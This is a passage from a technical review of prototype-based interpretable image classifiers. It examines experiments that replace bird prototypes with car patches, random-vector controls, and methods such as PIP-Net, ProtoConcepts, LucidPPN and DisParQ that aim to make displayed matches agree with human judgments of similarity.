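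They ran both methods with a set of unfamiliar birds too. It contains 2,044 ImageNet photographs from 13 classes that they did not find in CUB-200-2011, such as hens, vultures and king penguins. The separation may not be perfect, because one of the classes is "jay" and CUB-200-2011 includes several jays. The table shows average accuracy on the CUB-200-2011 test photographs over five runs:

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds, projected in training | Unfamiliar birds, substituted afterwards | Cars, projected in training | Cars, substituted afterwards |
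|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |

Projecting onto cars during training lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average, whereas substituting them afterwards lowered it by 3.6. Substitution hurt the smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, the most, lowering its accuracy by 6.7 points. For the two larger backbones, substituted cars did about as well as substituted birds. If accuracy depended on the prototypes showing something birdlike, the vultures and penguins should have done clearly better than the cars.

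Baniecki and Biecek compare their best car model, which reached 85.7%, with the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues reported for an ordinary ProtoViT. But Baniecki and Biecek's own ordinary ProtoViT reached 87.2%, so the fair estimate of the accuracy lost by using car prototypes is 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues also quote earlier results for plain backbones without prototypes: 83.95% for CaiT-XXS-24, 84.28% for DeiT-Small and 80.57% for DeiT-Tiny. The car models were more accurate than the plain classifier with one backbone and less accurate with the other two, although differences in training between the papers could account for a point or more.

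### Black wings and black car doors

Baniecki and Biecek displayed five of the DeiT-Small model's 2,000 car prototypes next to the bird patches that matched them best. One prototype seemed to link black wings with black car doors, and another a bird's belly with a headlight. A third seemed to respond to orange on both birds and cars, and a fourth paired a black head with a dark car window. In the predictions they examined, blue and red parts of birds often matched blue and red parts of cars. For the Bohemian waxwing, however, the bird parts in the three strongest matches resembled neither the prototypes nor each other.

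The researchers suggest that the model relies on color and accidental correlations for many predictions. They warn that, because of confirmation bias, such interpretations are only "a biased approximation" of what it has learned. A black wing and a black car door share a color, but also a smooth surface and a long curved edge. Explaining such matches by color could be a mistake, like assuming that the green catbird prototype studied by Nauta and colleagues responds to green.

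Two simple tests could settle this, but Baniecki and Biecek ran neither. One is to shift the hue of a blue bird's photograph and check whether its score against the blue car patch falls. The other is to show people a bird patch with four car patches and ask which one the model matched to it. If they are right much more than 25% of the time, the likeness is visible to people who don't already know the answer.

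If the color matches are real, they support a different conclusion from the one the paper draws. The substitution did not retrain the backbone, so any sensitivity to color was already in the ordinary bird model. Blue is a legitimate cue for a lazuli bunting, which has a bright blue head. Substitution selects the car patch closest to each bird prototype, so a backbone that encodes color would pair blue plumage with blue paint. Such a match would look absurd as an explanation, but the model and a person would both treat the two patches as similar in color.

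### How much the retrained last layer contributes

The altered models may have stayed accurate because the car patches lie so close to the original prototypes that the scores hardly change, or because the last layer learned new weights for scores that changed a lot. Only the first explanation would be evidence of false matches between birds and cars.

Accuracy before retraining helps to separate the influence of similarity from that of the last layer's weights. Chen and colleagues proved that confident predictions stay the same if the prototypes move only a little, so high accuracy without retraining would suggest that the car patches were close substitutes. Baniecki and Biecek plotted accuracy before and after retraining and found that it fell as they replaced more prototypes. They acknowledge that researchers need to separate the two influences.

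Substituting car patches after training gave about nine points more accuracy than projecting onto them during training, although both methods included training the last layer. The gap should have been small if the last layer could use any car patches equally well. Substitution presumably found closer vectors, because it searched all the car photographs for each prototype instead of about 41. But it also gave the last layer ten additional passes, starting from weights that already suited the bird prototypes, so the contribution of the closer vectors can't be determined from this comparison.

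ProtoViT may have made close car patches easier to find by subtracting the vector its backbone computes for the whole image from the vector of every square. The result for a headlight describes how the headlight differs from the whole car, so some of what distinguishes cars from birds may cancel out.

### Random vectors as a control

A control could replace the prototypes with random vectors, which resemble no image part, and retrain the last layer in the same way. If accuracy stayed near 85%, most of it would come from the last layer, and the car pictures would be incidental. If accuracy fell far below that of the car models, closeness to the original bird prototypes would matter. Baniecki and Biecek did not run this control, but later experiments on other kinds of models indicate what the result might be.

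Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues explain why random vectors can work in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Concept bottleneck models score an image for named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and predict the label from those scores. Suppose a latent vector has only two numbers, x and y, and a species' total is x − y. Two arbitrary directions give the scores s₁ = x + 2y and s₂ = 2x − y. Neither score means anything to a person, but (3s₂ − s₁)/5 equals x − y, so a retrained last layer can recover the exact total.

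More generally, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the latent vectors vary in only m independent directions, m random directions are almost always enough to reconstruct a linear classifier's predictions. The proof does not cover ProtoViT, which keeps only each prototype's best match in the photograph. Still, 2,000 scores per photograph give its last layer a great deal of information about the bird, whatever the prototypes show.

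They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of the same backbone without a concept layer. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

In another experiment, on computer-generated shapes, they replaced the trained last layer with a fixed rule that derives the class from the concepts as a person would understand them. One model, which had learned its concepts from pictures very unlike the test pictures, labeled every test picture correctly with the trained layer but only 21% of them with the fixed rule. A similar test for prototype networks would fix the last layer so that each prototype counts only toward its own species. Accuracy would then depend much more on whether each prototype matches the right birds.

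These results also weaken Baniecki and Biecek's suggestion that concept bottleneck models are a safer alternative because developers cannot swap labeled concepts for pictures of cars. That argument is strongest when people have labeled the concepts for the task. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a model that gets its concept labels from an automatic detector. After the researchers replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza", the model could still label birds correctly from one or two concepts. The detector had looked for each phrase only in pictures of the species it was assigned to, so the phrases worked as hidden species labels.

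In *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, Tao, Won and Choi (2026) directly compared real prototypes with random ones. Their system recognizes household objects and industrial parts using one prototype per object, which describes the object's three-dimensional shape. A small network learns to turn each photograph into a vector close to its object's prototype, and the system combines the result with an ordinary comparison of images. The researchers replaced the shape descriptions with those of random shapes, or gave each object another object's description, and retrained the small network.

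The real descriptions improved the system's final accuracy by at most one point over either replacement. Their advantage was larger in one test of the small network alone on household objects, where they reached 45.9%, against 42.9% for random shapes and 43.1% for swapped ones. This advantage did not appear with a different backbone.

Tao and colleagues also swapped the average image vectors that the system compares directly with each photograph. With no training after the swap, accuracy fell from between 40% and 80% to about 1% or 2%. The content of a prototype thus mattered little only when training could adapt to it. These numbers do not carry over to the car experiment, because the network that Tao and colleagues trained comes before the prototypes, whereas ProtoViT's last layer comes after them.

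### What accuracy says about unaltered models

A single accurate bird classifier with car prototypes is enough to show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that prototypes look right. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a less artificial case, a skin cancer classifier with 21 prototypes. The researchers wanted to remove ten, but doing so lowered accuracy substantially. They then sampled 25 additional prototypes and removed the ten along with nine of the new ones. The remaining 27 gave exactly the original test accuracy, so a developer could not have used accuracy to decide which of the two sets to trust.

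The car experiment does not show that an unaltered ProtoViT's matches look wrong. In the unaltered model, each prototype is a patch from a photograph of its own species. Ma and colleagues show one that consistently picks out the black face of the common yellowthroat at different sizes and poses. They chose the examples, so this is weak evidence that the model's matches look right.

Close matches between birds and cars also do not imply close matches between unlike bird parts. The separation loss applies only to the bird photographs, so it pushes patches of other birds, but not patches of cars, away from a species' prototypes. A headlight could therefore lie near a prototype of an auklet's eye even if the eyes and wings of other birds lie far from it. Measuring false matches among birds requires asking people about the matches that unaltered models make, as Davoodi and colleagues did for six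 other prototype networks.

The substitution also requires full access to the model and does not apply to every prototype network. PIP-Net, for example, has no projection step, because the pictures only illustrate its channels. But a developer could illustrate those channels with car patches without changing any predictions, so PIP-Net's accuracy is even weaker evidence about the pictures that users see.

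Unfamiliar birds are a more realistic risk than cars. A user would notice a headlight at once, but most users could mistake a small patch of a vulture's plumage for a reasonable prototype of another dark bird. With CaiT-XXS-24, substituting the unfamiliar birds lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, a drop that a developer who projected prototypes onto photographs from the wrong source could easily overlook.

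## Changing the model or the display so that matches make sense to people

Baniecki and Biecek changed a model's prototypes so that its matches looked absurd, but most researchers who work on the mismatch between latent and human similarity want the displayed matches to agree with what people see. They have tried changing how a network learns which patches belong together, what the display shows for each prototype, and which backbone the network starts from.

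Studies of changes to the model or display measure accuracy, people's ability to predict the model, or perceived likeness. Ratings of likeness are the most direct evidence of whether matches make sense to people, but few researchers collect them.

### Altered copies that must share a prototype

In *PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues attributed the mismatch between latent and human similarity to the assumption that pictures with the same label contain the same prototypes. Their example is a network that sorts clip-art scenes into those containing a sun or a dog and those containing neither. A person would describe the first class with two prototypes, a sun and a dog. A network with few prototypes could satisfy ProtoPNet's cluster loss by placing suns and dogs close together in latent space and using a single prototype for both. It would label every scene correctly but pair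 a dog with a sun in its explanation. This example illustrates what such networks could learn and is not a measured result.

PIP-Net starts learning its prototypes before it uses any labels. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph with TrivialAugment, a standard procedure that applies a randomly chosen alteration at a random strength. With ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional backbone, each copy becomes a grid of 26 by 26 positions with 768 numbers at each, one per prototype. A softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. With z′ and z″ for the shares of the same patch in the two copies, the alignment loss for that patch is

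loss = −log(z′ · z″).

An invented example with three prototypes shows what the loss rewards:

| Shares in one copy | Shares in the other copy | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The loss is zero only if both copies of the patch belong entirely to the same prototype. Another loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of training pictures. Without it, the network could assign every patch to one prototype. A sun and its altered copy have to share a prototype, but nothing at this stage rewards the network for assigning a sun and a dog to the same one. The network is then trained with class labels too, with both losses still active.

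The choice of alterations therefore determines which images the network learns to treat as similar. Nauta and colleagues wanted alterations that would leave the two copies looking similar to people. If a developer added strong hue changes, the network would learn to ignore hue, and a red wing and a blue wing could end up with the same prototype. The method covers only the variations that the developer includes, as is also true of the random JPEG compression that Hoffmann and colleagues added to training.

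The alignment loss also addresses missed matches more directly than false ones. It brings together two versions of the same patch but never compares patches from different photographs. Two patches that look different to people can therefore still share a prototype, although spreading the patches over many prototypes makes this less likely.

With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 with about 495 prototypes in total. A typical prediction uses four prototypes of the chosen species, far fewer than a user of ProtoPNet has to inspect. PIP-Net can also indicate that none of its prototypes is present, which ProtoPNet cannot do. A version trained on cats and dogs, with its threshold set to accept 95% of pet photographs, accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

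Nauta and colleagues computed part purity to check whether the prototypes mean something to people. For each prototype, they took the ten photographs with the highest scores and counted how often the matched patch contained the center of the same labeled bird part.

| Network | Backbone | Part purity on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 14% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 36% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 46% |
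| PIP-Net, before training on labels | ResNet | 29% |
| PIP-Net, after training on labels | ResNet | 65% |
| PIP-Net, before training on labels | ConvNeXt | 60% |
| PIP-Net, after training on labels | ConvNeXt | 93% |

Purity rose by about 35 points with either backbone when training on labels began. Labels therefore helped the prototypes specialize in bird parts, which complicates the argument that labels cause the mismatch. The backbone mattered almost as much, since PIP-Net's purity was 28 points lower with a ResNet.

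Part purity, like the consistency score of Huang and colleagues, ignores what a part looks like, so it does not measure how similar things look to people. It can also be too strict. Nauta and colleagues mention that a prototype might match anything bright blue, which people would understand immediately even though it corresponds to no single part.

### Several patches for each prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows the user several patches for each prototype, to make it clearer which property of a patch the network responds to. This display is faithful only if all of the patches count equally in the model's calculation. In the paper's method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is therefore a ball in latent space instead of a single point, and every latent patch inside the ball gets the same score.

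With d for the squared distance from a latent patch to the center, and r for the radius, the score is

score = min[ log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) ].

The second term caps the score, and the formula as printed applies this cap wherever d is below r. For example, if r is 0.5, the cap is about 1.10. Patches with d = 0.01 and d = 0.4 would score 4.61 and 1.25 in ProtoPNet, but both score 1.10 in ProtoConcepts. A patch outside the ball with d = 1 scores 0.69 in both models. The training patches inside the ball are interchangeable, so the display can show any of them, and ProtoConcepts skips projection.

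Two additional training terms control the balls. One pulls several of a species' prototypes, up to ten, toward some patch of each training photograph, so that the balls contain more training patches. The other penalizes large radii, because large balls take in patches with little in common. But if the balls are small, many contain no training patch, and the program has to delete them because it has nothing to display.

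Ma and colleagues measured part of this trade-off in a version of ProtoPool that starts with 202 prototypes. With a starting radius of 4.0, only 61 prototypes remained and accuracy was 81.5%. With 4.5, 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2%, and with 5.0, all 202 remained and accuracy was 85.0%. Accuracy dropped when the balls started too small but barely changed as they grew larger, so a developer could not use it to detect when a ball begins to mix dissimilar patches.

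Showing several patches for a prototype can correct a wrong guess about what it represents. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed one patch with a red throat, and a user would conclude that the network had recognized the red throat. The ProtoConcepts display for the same bird included both red and gray throats, all below a gray head and above a white breast. The prototype evidently represented the head and its transition to the body, and red was not essential.

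The user still has to infer the common property, and the display helps only by ruling out properties that vary among the patches. If all the patches in a ball show the same blue, the same curve and the same fine barring, the user can't tell which of the three matters. This is likely when the patches all come from one species, since those birds share most of their features. Prototypes that several species share are easier to interpret. In one example, patches from orchard orioles and eastern towhees showed that the shared feature was a slender beak on a black head. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly describe what a prototype means.

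With most backbones, accuracy on birds stayed within about a point of the original networks. To test the explanations, the researchers selected ten test photographs and showed participants the strongest prototypes for the model's two most probable classes, without the probabilities. Participants had to say which class the model had chosen. After the researchers removed one response from each group of 50, average accuracy was 62.1% with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet (p = 0.003). The 51.5% that Borycki and colleagues list in their comparison is evidently this ProtoPNet result.

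The gain of about ten points is in predicting the model's choice, and participants did not rate how alike the patches looked. Those who saw ProtoConcepts also saw more pictures for each class, so they may have compared the bird with a larger sample of each species without working out what any prototype stood for. The study used only ten photographs, so the result may also depend on which ones the researchers happened to select.

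### Separate scores for color and grayscale form

After training, importance scores estimate how much a prototype responds to color, shape and texture. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) instead built a network that computes color separately, so the display can give color its own score.

One branch uses a ConvNeXt backbone to process a grayscale copy of the photograph. For each prototype, it produces a 28-by-28 map of scores between 0 and 1 for how well the form at each position matches. The color branch receives the color photograph shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Its layers process each pixel separately, so its output depends on the average color of a small area and not on outlines or patterns. The program multiplies the two maps position by position, takes the highest product for each prototype, and averages these products over the prototypes of a species. The best version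 has 12 prototypes per species.

Suppose a bird's head scores 0.9 for form but only 0.2 for color against a species' head prototype. The product is 0.18, and the user can see from the two scores that the head has the right form but the wrong color. When ProtoPNet matches a brown bird to the green catbird prototype, it gives a single score that doesn't separate form from color.

The two scores have to come from the same position. If the head scores 0.9 for form and 0.3 for color, and the wing scores 0.5 for form and 0.8 for color, the highest product is 0.40, on the wing. Multiplying the best form score by the best color score would give 0.72, which the network never uses.

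LucidPPN also lets users compare prototypes of the same body part, such as the head, across species. During training it uses masks from PDiscoNet, a network that learns from class labels alone to divide an object into parts. The masks tie the first prototype of every species to the same body part, the second to another, and so on. The display shows each prototype as five grayscale patches, a bar of typical colors and five color patches.

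To find out how much the network depends on color, Pach and colleagues randomly changed the hue of the test photographs. Changing the hue alone would also change the brightness, so they rescaled each pixel to keep its brightness the same.

| Model | Accuracy, original birds | Accuracy, changed hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Grayscale branch of LucidPPN alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

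The grayscale branch is unaffected by design, because its input barely changes. PIP-Net lost 31 points, so the alterations in its training had not taught it to ignore hue. Relying on hue may not be a fault, since people also use color to identify birds and would notice that a blue bird had turned orange. But PIP-Net's display does not show how much of a match depends on color, which is a problem for its users.

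LucidPPN lost ten points and did worse on the recolored birds than its grayscale branch alone, because a wrong color lowers the product even where the form is right. On unaltered photographs, color added little. In a separate comparison, the full model reached 81.8% on birds and the grayscale branch 80.4%. Both reached 91.7% on Stanford Cars, which makes sense because one car model comes in many colors. These differences are small partly because the loss function trains the grayscale branch to classify as well as it can by itself.

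LucidPPN was more accurate than PIP-Net on cars (91.6% vs. 88.2%) and flowers (95.0% vs. 91.8%), but less accurate on birds (81.5% vs. 84.3%) and dogs (79.4% vs. 80.8%).

Pach and colleagues also ran a study with 60 people, 30 for each model. As in the ProtoConcepts study and one of HIVE's tasks, participants saw explanations for competing classes without scores and had to pick the class the model had chosen. Each person answered ten two-class questions. Average accuracy was 67.9% with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net (p = 0.044), a difference of less than one correct answer per person. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in LucidPPN's favor. A two-sided test on the same averages and standard deviations would give about 0.09, so the evidence for a difference is modest.

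The cause of the gain is also unclear. The LucidPPN display has separate color information, but it also compares the same body parts for both species, which alone could make the choice easier. Both models had labeled every bird in the study correctly, so a participant who recognized which species' patches resembled the bird would have picked the model's choice without understanding the model. The study did not measure whether people found the matches more alike.

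The separation is incomplete. Shape and texture are still mixed in the grayscale branch, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge, so a high form score could come from a bird's outline or from its stripes. Brightness affects both branches, because the color branch receives ordinary color pixels and can distinguish black from white. Shrinking the photograph also blends fine color patterns, so a thin red stripe may reach the color branch as dull brown.

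### Penalizing texture

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) address the mixture of shape and texture by discouraging their network from using texture. The network has a ResNet-50 backbone and five prototypes per class. During training, they leave each picture clean or apply blur, speckle noise or random color changes. An extra part of the network, the texture head, learns to identify which of the four versions it has received. A gradient reversal layer between the backbone and this head flips the sign of the training signal, so the backbone learns to make the four versions hard to tell apart.

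The researchers tested the result on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. In 450 of them, both objects belonged to the network's ten classes. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of labels that matched neither object.

| Model | Label matches shape | Label matches texture | Label matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% | 25.8% |
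| ResNet-50 with texture penalty | 19.1% | 48.2% | 32.7% |
| Prototypes without texture penalty | 16.2% | 62.8% | 21.0% |
| Prototypes with texture penalty | 29.8% | 29.7% | 40.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 33.8% | 39.8% | 26.4% |

Prototypes alone slightly increased the network's reliance on texture. Together with the penalty, they cut texture-based labels almost in half, but shape-based labels rose by only 11 points. More than half of the lost texture labels became labels that matched neither object. The network relied less on texture but did not become good at recognizing shape. On ordinary photographs of the ten classes, its accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 99.1% for the plain ResNet-50.

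The penalty discourages the backbone from keeping any information that distinguishes clean pictures from blurred, noisy or recolored ones, so it does not act on texture specifically. Because one of the four versions is recolored, the backbone may also lose information about color. As in PIP-Net, the developer's list of alterations determines what the network ignores.

Suppressing texture could make matches between bird photographs look worse. People see spots and bars, and some species differ mainly in these patterns. A network that ignored them could match a streaked breast to a plain one, and the user would see a false match. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues studied accuracy and the cues behind it, not the quality of explanations, and they did not test birds or show any matches to people. Their prototypes would also be hard to display, because each score averages the best-matching half of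 all positions in the picture, and training has no projection step to tie a prototype to a real image part.

### Separating which part from how it looks

The PIP-Net, ProtoConcepts and LucidPPN displays all leave some doubt about how much variation a prototype allows. DisParQ, the 2026 model by Pardyl and colleagues, stores this variation separately. It learns 1,024 part concepts on an unchanged DINOv2 backbone, without class labels, and selects 16 of them for each picture. It then computes the difference between the average vector of each concept's region and the concept's prototype, and replaces this difference with codes from a fixed list. The result is called an attribute. For example, a concept might stand for a wheel and its attribute for the type of wheel.

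A small transformer predicts DINOv2's vector for the whole picture from the concepts, their locations and their attributes. A classifier trained on the predicted vectors reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 89.4% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 83.4% and 90.4% for the original DINOv2 vectors. Without the attributes, accuracy fell by 12.2 points, so the concepts alone leave out much of what the classifier uses.

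Pardyl and colleagues collected consistency ratings from 120 participants, hiding the method names and displaying all concepts in the same way. These ratings measured perceived likeness, which the studies of ProtoConcepts and LucidPPN did not.

DisParQ's lead over both PIP-Net and CFM was significant overall (p < 0.001) and on birds, but on cars only its lead over CFM was significant. The low ratings for all three methods on PartImageNet suggest that consistent concepts may be easier to learn, or to recognize, when all the pictures show the same kind of object.

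There are several reasons for caution about the size of the advantage:

- **Few concepts.** The study used three sets of questions with 40 participants each. Across the sets, it covered seven concepts per method from each collection of pictures. The statistical tests compare participants, so they do not show how much the result would change with other concepts.
- **Best matches only.** Participants saw the patches with the strongest matches. A concept's weaker matches may look less alike, and users encounter those too.
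- **The PIP-Net version.** In the other experiments by Pardyl and colleagues, PIP-Net uses an unchanged DINOv2 backbone. Its part purity on birds was then 47.0%, compared with the 93% that Nauta and colleagues measured with ConvNeXt. The two measurements follow different procedures, but if participants saw the DINOv2 version, they probably judged a weaker PIP-Net than the original.

The ratings also measure whether a concept's patches resemble each other, and a new patch might still look unlike them. The task of finding the matching region in a new picture did not test whether the new patch looks similar, because people can find the region by recognizing the part.

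The attributes may be the more promising step toward visual likeness. Of all the regions that DisParQ assigned to its beak concept, the four with attributes closest to those of an evening grosbeak's beak all belonged to other evening grosbeaks. A display could use the attributes to choose examples that show the same part and also look similar. Participants did not see examples chosen this way, so it is unknown whether they would have given higher ratings.

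Users also cannot follow DisParQ's decision by adding up scores, as they can with PIP-Net, because a transformer combines the concepts. Pardyl and colleagues instead remove one concept at a time and measure how much the predicted class's score falls. In 25 examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall.

### Backbones tuned to human similarity judgments

Another approach is to train the latent space directly on what people find similar. In 2020, *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* showed that a simple linear transformation of a network's vectors can help. Distances between the transformed vectors predicted people's choices between bird images 90.3% of the time, up from 67.8% before the transformation.

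Later researchers retrained backbones on human choices, often taken from NIGHTS, the dataset on which Croce and colleagues tested their robust backbones. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, a 2024 paper by Sundaram and colleagues, found that this kind of training improved results on tasks including counting, depth estimation and image retrieval. However, it can worsen classification of natural images.

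In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested with 119 participants whether such a backbone is also easier for people to understand. They compared DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 retrained on NIGHTS, and the newer DINOv3. For each backbone, they trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 7,680 features. They then chose the three features that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet pictures.

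Participants saw a computer-generated image that activates the feature strongly, nine photographs with high activation, and heatmaps of where the feature occurs in them. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. The score is based on the clicked pixel's rank among all pixels in the new photograph's heatmap. A pixel of average activation scores 50% and the strongest pixel scores 100%. For example, if 70% of pixels are at or below the average and the clicked pixel is at the 91st percentile, the click ranks 70% of the way from average to strongest and scores 85%.

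| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | Median click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 retrained on NIGHTS | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

The retrained backbone scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Colin and colleagues found that its features covered smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the picture, but also looked less rich. They consider this a plausible reason for the seven-point loss in ImageNet accuracy. If the retraining removes details that people rarely notice, accuracy could fall more for species that differ only in those details. A clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow might then become near neighbors, a match that would be useless to a birder even though most people would find it sensible.

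The experiment measured whether people could predict where a feature would occur. It did not test whether the retrained backbone retrieves stored examples that look more like the new picture, or whether prototypes built on it give better explanations. Its high agreement on NIGHTS suggests that it would likely retrieve more similar-looking neighbors for whole images, but 95.5% probably overstates its agreement on other pictures because the retraining used the same dataset.

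In a second 2026 paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, the same researchers gave 228 participants the clicking task for six backbones, none of them retrained on human choices. They compared the click scores with fine-grained agreement with people, measured on NIGHTS, and with coarse-grained agreement, measured on a task in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures of everyday objects. The odd-one-out task depends mostly on what the objects are.

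| Backbone | Click score | Fine-grained agreement | Coarse-grained agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| DINOv3 | 80.0% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 85.1% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 86.8% | 41.9% |

Across six backbones, coarse-grained agreement predicted the click scores (r = 0.84, p = 0.04), but fine-grained agreement did not (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). This is compatible with the retraining experiment, where training on fine-grained choices raised the scores. The backbones differ by only about four points in fine-grained agreement, too little to reveal much of an effect, while retraining added almost nine points and also changed the features in other ways. The correlation with coarse-grained agreement is weak evidence, since it rests on only six backbones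 and is one of three correlations that Colin and colleagues tested.

The two backbones trained on labels had the highest click scores. Training on labels can place pictures close together in latent space even when they look different, but it may also produce features that are easy to locate, such as whole object parts. A developer who picks a backbone for its click score could therefore get features that people can find in a picture, but neighbors that share a label and do not look alike.
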